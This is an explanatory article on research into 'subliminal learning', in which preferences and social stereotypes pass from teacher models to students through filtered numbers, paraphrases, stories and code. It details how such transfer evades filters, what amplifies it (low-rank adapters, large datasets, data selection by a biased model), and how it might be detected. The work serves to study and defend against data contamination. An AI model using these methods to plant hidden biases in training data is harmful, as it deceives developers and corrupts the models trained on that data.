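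In 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to what they called divergence tokens. Suppose two teachers, one that loves owls and one that loves cats, continue the same sequence of numbers. They would choose the same next token at most positions and different ones at a few. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), most of the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left those few positions out of the student's training. Schrodi and colleagues also found that the preference still passed on when they excluded numbers that were tied to particular animals in an earlier theory. Under that theory, making "owl" more likely also made "087" more likely.

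This suggests a repair, but it requires information that isn't in the dataset. To find the divergence tokens, a developer needs access to the teacher and some idea of how it would have written without the trait.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how a student model could learn to love cats from a few unusual numbers. They found that the instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal representations in much the same direction whatever the model is writing about. This shift resembles the steering that Li and colleagues used against toxicity. It makes the model mention cats, which a filter can catch, but it also slightly alters the model's choice of numbers in a way peculiar to that model. A student that learns to reproduce those choices learns nearly the same shift, and so comes to like cats too. When Blank and colleagues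 removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Removing it from a trained student eliminated more than half of the effect, so this direction explains much, but not all, of the transfer.

### Faithful paraphrases

Number lists are unusual training data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) is the closest test of restructuring, because its teacher models rewrote ordinary sentences without changing the meaning. GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates several times each, with or without an instruction to love a certain animal. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words linked to the animal. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

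They also tried sentences that attacked the animal, calling dolphins vicious bullies, for example. The table gives the share of answers that named the animal as a favourite:

| Sentences | Before fine-tuning | Teacher with no preference | Teacher that loved the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated: dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Unrelated: eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% |
| Unrelated: owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% |
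| Unrelated: elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% |
| Unrelated: wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Hostile: dolphin | 31.8% | 34.4% | 52.5% |
| Hostile: eagle | 14.0% | 13.5% | 26.3% |

A teacher model that favored dolphins raised its student's preference for them by 19 points more than a neutral teacher did. When every sentence it paraphrased was hostile to dolphins, it still raised the preference by 18 points. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same hostile sentences had no clear effect, so exposure to text about dolphins doesn't alone explain the result.

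A few paraphrases did soften the attacks. For example, the teacher turned a claim that ecosystems would gain from reallocating dolphin budgets into a call to redirect funds *towards* dolphins. Checks on a sample found such slips in 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases and 0.1% of the eagle ones, which seems too few to account for the effect.

Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and the hostile sentences covered only those two. Dogs and flies had shown no effect in an earlier draft that used a different paraphrasing instruction. The small differences for elephants and wolves are weak evidence, because the study's margins of error reflect variation between questions rather than between repeated training runs, and eagles rose by 5 points even with a neutral teacher.

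It is also unclear how much of the teacher's attitude passes to the student. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by teachers that hated cats. Those students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of teachers that loved cats and 8% for the original model. They had apparently learned to mention cats rather than to hate them. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. Gisler and colleagues tested no teachers that hated dolphins, so their students may have become preoccupied with dolphins as much as fond of them.

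These teachers put a new trait into neutral or hostile text. The experiment therefore shows that rewriting can add a bias, but not that a bias already in the text survives rewriting by a neutral model. A neutral model would choose its own words and presumably replace many of the telltale tokens.

### Does the effect depend on how the student is trained?

Developers can fine-tune a model by adjusting all its weights, which they call full fine-tuning, or by freezing them and training a small addition called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Suppose one part of a model is a grid of weights, $W$, with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. The adapter changes it to:

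$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has 4,000 rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,000 columns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The adapter's rank is $r$. At rank 8, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million and can change the grid in only eight directions.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5 on numbers with adapters of different ranks. They found that the effect usually rose with rank and then fell:

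| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 29.3% |

Full fine-tuning produced no effect. The preference also did not reliably appear outside the setting in which the student had learned it. Qwen's standard instruction begins with a statement that the model is Qwen. The rank-32 student, trained with that instruction, named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with it and 12.9% when tested without it. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of low-rank adapters.

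The original results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the effect is fragile. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects on OpenAI's models, but only patchy ones on models with public weights. Cloud's and Gisler's teams both fine-tuned OpenAI's models through the company's own service, whose method OpenAI does not publish. The results fit the critique if the service uses adapters, but refute it if the service adjusts all the weights. The need for matching instructions is also less reassuring than it sounds, since many users keep a model's standard instruction.

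Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later showed that the rise and fall occurred because Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the lowest ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily from there. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Feng and colleagues also transferred preferences for frogs and rabbits, which Blank and colleagues had found did not transfer.

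Full fine-tuning also worked, given enough data, so adapters are not essential. With 500,000 different examples it passed on the love of cats strongly, although a preference for dogs needed a million. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times worked poorly by comparison. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable weights can memorise a small dataset, as the networks that ignored reweighting did. With more examples, the simplest way to fit them all is to copy whatever made the teacher produce those numbers.

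For each rank, however, they reported the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. A developer would normally choose the learning rate whose model best predicts new examples. With that choice, models still learned the preference for cats or dolphins at low ranks, but barely learned the one for owls or dogs. Whether a file of numbers passes on a preference can therefore depend on the training run, and nobody can tell from the file alone.

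### Stereotypes in harmless-looking text

A preference for an animal is very different from a social bias. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and computer code could carry stereotypes about religion, race, gender and poverty after filters had removed every example that referred to the relevant group. They measured bias in the student models with BBQ, a set of questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, such as which of two people committed a crime. The right answer is always "unknown". The bias score rises when a model names someone more often, and when more of those answers match the stereotype.

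After training on stories, the average score rose by 25.2 points for a student built on Llama, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo 2. Training on code had less effect, with rises of 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the effect because they are the highest values reached at any stage of training. The Llama student trained on stories, for example, had risen by 21.6 points after three passes through the data.

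The Llama student's score rose sharply only when its teacher had both weakened safety training and the stereotype. In the controls, stories from an ordinary teacher lowered the score by 3.4 points, and stories from a teacher with weakened safety training but no stereotype raised it by 4.7. In the test of religious bias, the student's score rose by 31.7 points for Muslims but fell by an average of 3.0 for other religions.

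As in the earlier experiments, the effect depended on a match between teacher and student. Stories from a Mistral teacher raised a Mistral student's score by 19.3 points, compared with 6.6 for stories from a Llama teacher. An OLMo 2 student's score rose by 13.5 points with stories from its own model family and fell by 2.7 with stories from Llama.

Mathematical data passed on almost nothing, with no rise above 2.5 points. Cho and colleagues think that solutions to problems with fixed answers leave a writer too little choice of words. But Cloud and colleagues did pass on harmful behaviour through mathematical reasoning, so limiting the data to mathematics may not be enough to prevent this.

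Teachers given the opposite, favourable stereotype had about a tenth as much effect on students' free-form answers. This suggests that hidden signals mostly strengthen associations the student already has from its first training. If so, a student that had learned less of the stereotype from human text might be harder to influence this way.

Cho and colleagues also tried to detect the problem before training. For each answer $r$ to a prompt $p$, they calculated how much more likely the answer becomes when the model is told a stereotype $s$:

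$$w=\log P(r\mid p,s)-\log P(r\mid p)$$

A single answer reveals little, but an unusually high average suggests that the teacher had that stereotype. The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender one. The test works only for someone who already suspects a particular stereotype and can run a suitable model.

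### From model-written text to human-written text

The theorem doesn't cover text that people wrote, because people don't share starting weights with a language model. Bias in human writing reaches a model mainly through meanings and associations that any model can learn, including proxies. Experiments on OLMo 2's pretraining text suggest that a filter may well miss many of them, but this is a different problem from subliminal learning, which is not evidence for it.

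Some cases that look subliminal may be caused by telling words left in the data. In the phantom transfer experiments, teachers that favoured, for example, Catholicism answered everyday questions, and students trained on the filtered answers picked up the preference even when they came from other model families. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the filtered answers still contained a telling word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they regenerated the data and filtered them with a different model as judge, low-rank students named Catholicism about half as often. Transfer between families was much weaker when the data contained only numbers. After training on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, while a Qwen student named them in 57–80%.

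Human-written data can still pick up a model's trait if a model decides which data to keep. Feng and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it score 1.55 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, using a calculation much like the one Cho and colleagues used for detection. They dropped the entries that mentioned owls and kept the 37,209 pairs that best fitted the instruction. A student model trained on the start of each answer then wrote about owls more often, although no model had written any of the text. This selection was extreme because it kept only about 2% of the pairs and chose them for the trait itself. A model that screens web pages for quality would probably have a much weaker effect.

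The risk is greatest when a developer uses a model to rewrite or generate text and then trains a copy of the same model on the result. A rewriter from another model family should pass on much less of the trait if no readable traces remain. Gisler and colleagues also recommend recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. For example, asking the teacher model for its favourite animal reveals a love of dolphins that nobody could find in 10,000 paraphrases about microscopes and software.
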